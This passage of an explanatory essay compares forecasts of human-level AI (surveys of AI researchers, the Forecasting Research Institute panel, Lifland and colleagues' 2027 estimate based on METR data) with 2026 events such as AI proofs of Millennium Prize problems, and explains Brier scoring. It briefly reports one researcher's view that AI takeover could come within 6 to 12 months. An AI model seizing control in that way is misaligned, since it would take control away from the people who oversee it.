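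Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. When they extended several recent trends, most of the results put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

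The case for 2027 therefore depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is rough. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and a true figure near the bottom of that range would weaken the case considerably. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn their main conclusions. Their dates have also moved later and then earlier within a year, so they could easily move again.

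Others changed their views after METR's report too, but not all of them forecast 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, which includes a section on the many sceptics. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

### What a larger panel expected

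The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

For this round, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system could cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor and still qualify. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then estimated the year in which the panel would agree, assuming that it did.

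The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 under the same assumption. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%) and 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), so the overall chance reaches 50% only after 2050.

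| Forecast | Milestone | Physical work included? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than people | Yes | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | No | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI: nearly all non-physical professional work | No | 2050, if before 2100 |

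The panel's experts gave a slightly later date for AGI than the survey's 2047 for HLMI, even though their AGI is easier to reach. It needs no robots, may fail at some tasks and may cost more than a person. The experts may have been more cautious than the AI researchers. The wording may also have mattered, because the panel considered occupations, and the 2023 respondents gave a much later date for occupations (2116) than for tasks. The panel's date is still decades earlier than 2116.

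The panel also answered before the events that changed many minds in the autumn, and AI progress had already nearly overtaken some of its short-term forecasts. METR measures the longest software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI system can complete with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

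### Newer surveys of AI researchers

The 2023 survey is no longer the latest in its series. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and has since published them on its website. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part in December 2024, and that their median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematics problem was about 2054. That survey is also two years old now, so it can't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

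In a different survey of AI researchers, reported in November 2026, more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is a view about policy, which someone could hold whether they expected HLMI in 2027 or 2060.

### The task forecasts against events

The 2023 respondents also forecast when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. These tasks are narrower than HLMI and easier to check. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

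One of those six was solving a famous mathematics problem. Respondents imagined giving an AI a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and estimated when it would be able to "solve one without more input from humans". (In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.) The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within about 27 years, or by around 2050.

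It took three years, since Todd dates the first AI solution of a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, to September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, followed in November, also with AI. The survey's wording covers any long-standing problem on such a list, not only the Millennium problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Most of those solutions came from a single OpenAI project. Mowshowitz reported that month, in *New Math from OpenAI*, that the company's model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. This is very close to what the survey described.

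The exact wording matters for a second mathematical task, which requires AI to think of theorems worthy of top journals and to prove them "routinely and autonomously". Respondents' forecasts for this task reach 50% in the 2040s. The results of 2026 are major progress towards it, but solving problems that people have already posed does not show that AI can choose worthwhile new ones.

Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website with secure payment integration from a set of specifications. That forecast now looks about right or slightly late, since the best systems could already complete most three-hour programming tasks in May 2026.

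The physical example is wiring a new house without further help from people, which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2040. No lab appears to have shown a robot doing this. Success in mathematics gives little direct evidence about whether that forecast is too early or too late.

### Were forecasters in general too slow?

Todd, who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He concluded that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

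He included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

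Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different group, whose median forecasts on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, far earlier than the researchers in the 2023 survey did. Their accuracy over one year doesn't show that their HLMI dates are right, but it doesn't support the researchers' later dates either.

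Experts also disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. In a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

### Why solving hard mathematics early is not HLMI

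Because HLMI covers every task, it arrives only when machines can do the last one. Achieving the mathematics more than twenty years sooner would not bring HLMI forward unless the mathematics would otherwise have been the last task achieved.

Respondents expected AI to solve the unsolved mathematics problem about ten years after it could wire a house, and slightly after HLMI itself. Placing the problem after HLMI isn't quite a contradiction, because different people answered the two questions, and machines might not need to solve such a problem to reach HLMI, since no human worker can reliably do so. AI has therefore completed a task that respondents ranked among the hardest of the 39.

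The errors in Todd's comparison went mostly in the same direction, in programming and revenue as well as mathematics, which suggests that forecasters underestimated the general pace of progress. The early success in mathematics would be weaker evidence on its own. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because it requires no physical work and computers can check many of the answers. A few large misses are also to be expected among 39 forecasts, and people tend to notice the most dramatic one.

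Progress in automating mental work could also lead to physical work being automated sooner. The 2023 respondents expected the job of AI researcher to become automatable after 2050, later than any of the 39 tasks. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI could take over that job in 2027, it could then speed up research on robots too. Building and testing the robots would still take time, even with excellent designs.

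So 2047, the respondents' 50% date for HLMI, looks too late. It is less clear that 10% was too low for 2027, since machines have about a year left to become better and cheaper than people at every job, physical or mental.

### How to score a 10% forecast

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If HLMI does not arrive by the end of 2027, a 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, and a 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. If it does arrive, the two scores swap.

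One such score cannot show whether 10% was the right probability. If HLMI doesn't arrive, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0% scores a perfect 0, so both beat a forecast of 10%, even if 10% was the best possible estimate. Accurate probabilities reliably score better only over many forecasts. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For events that happen one time in ten, always saying 10% gives an average of 0.09, always saying 0% gives 0.10, and always saying 90% gives 0.73.

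Respondents to the 2016 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, by 2025. It did not arrive, so their forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better. Anyone who had retold it as "experts expect HLMI by 2025", and meant a 90% chance, would have scored 0.81. The outcome counts heavily against the retelling but barely tests the original forecast. If the right figure was 10%, the chance of no HLMI by 2025 was 90%, and if it was 1%, the chance was 99%. The outcome therefore favors the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1. Had HLMI arrived, that would have favored 10% over 1% by ten to one.

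The 2022 and 2023 surveys add little to this test because all three forecasts concern the same event. If HLMI has not arrived by 2030, when all their 10% dates will have passed, each forecast will score 0.01, but the three scores will be closer to one result counted three times than to three separate successes.

The 39 tasks are a better test because they are separate events with different dates. If the respondents' probabilities were well calibrated, about half of the tasks should become feasible by their 50% dates, and about a tenth by their 10% dates. The results would not be fully independent, though, since a general speed-up in AI would make many tasks feasible sooner.
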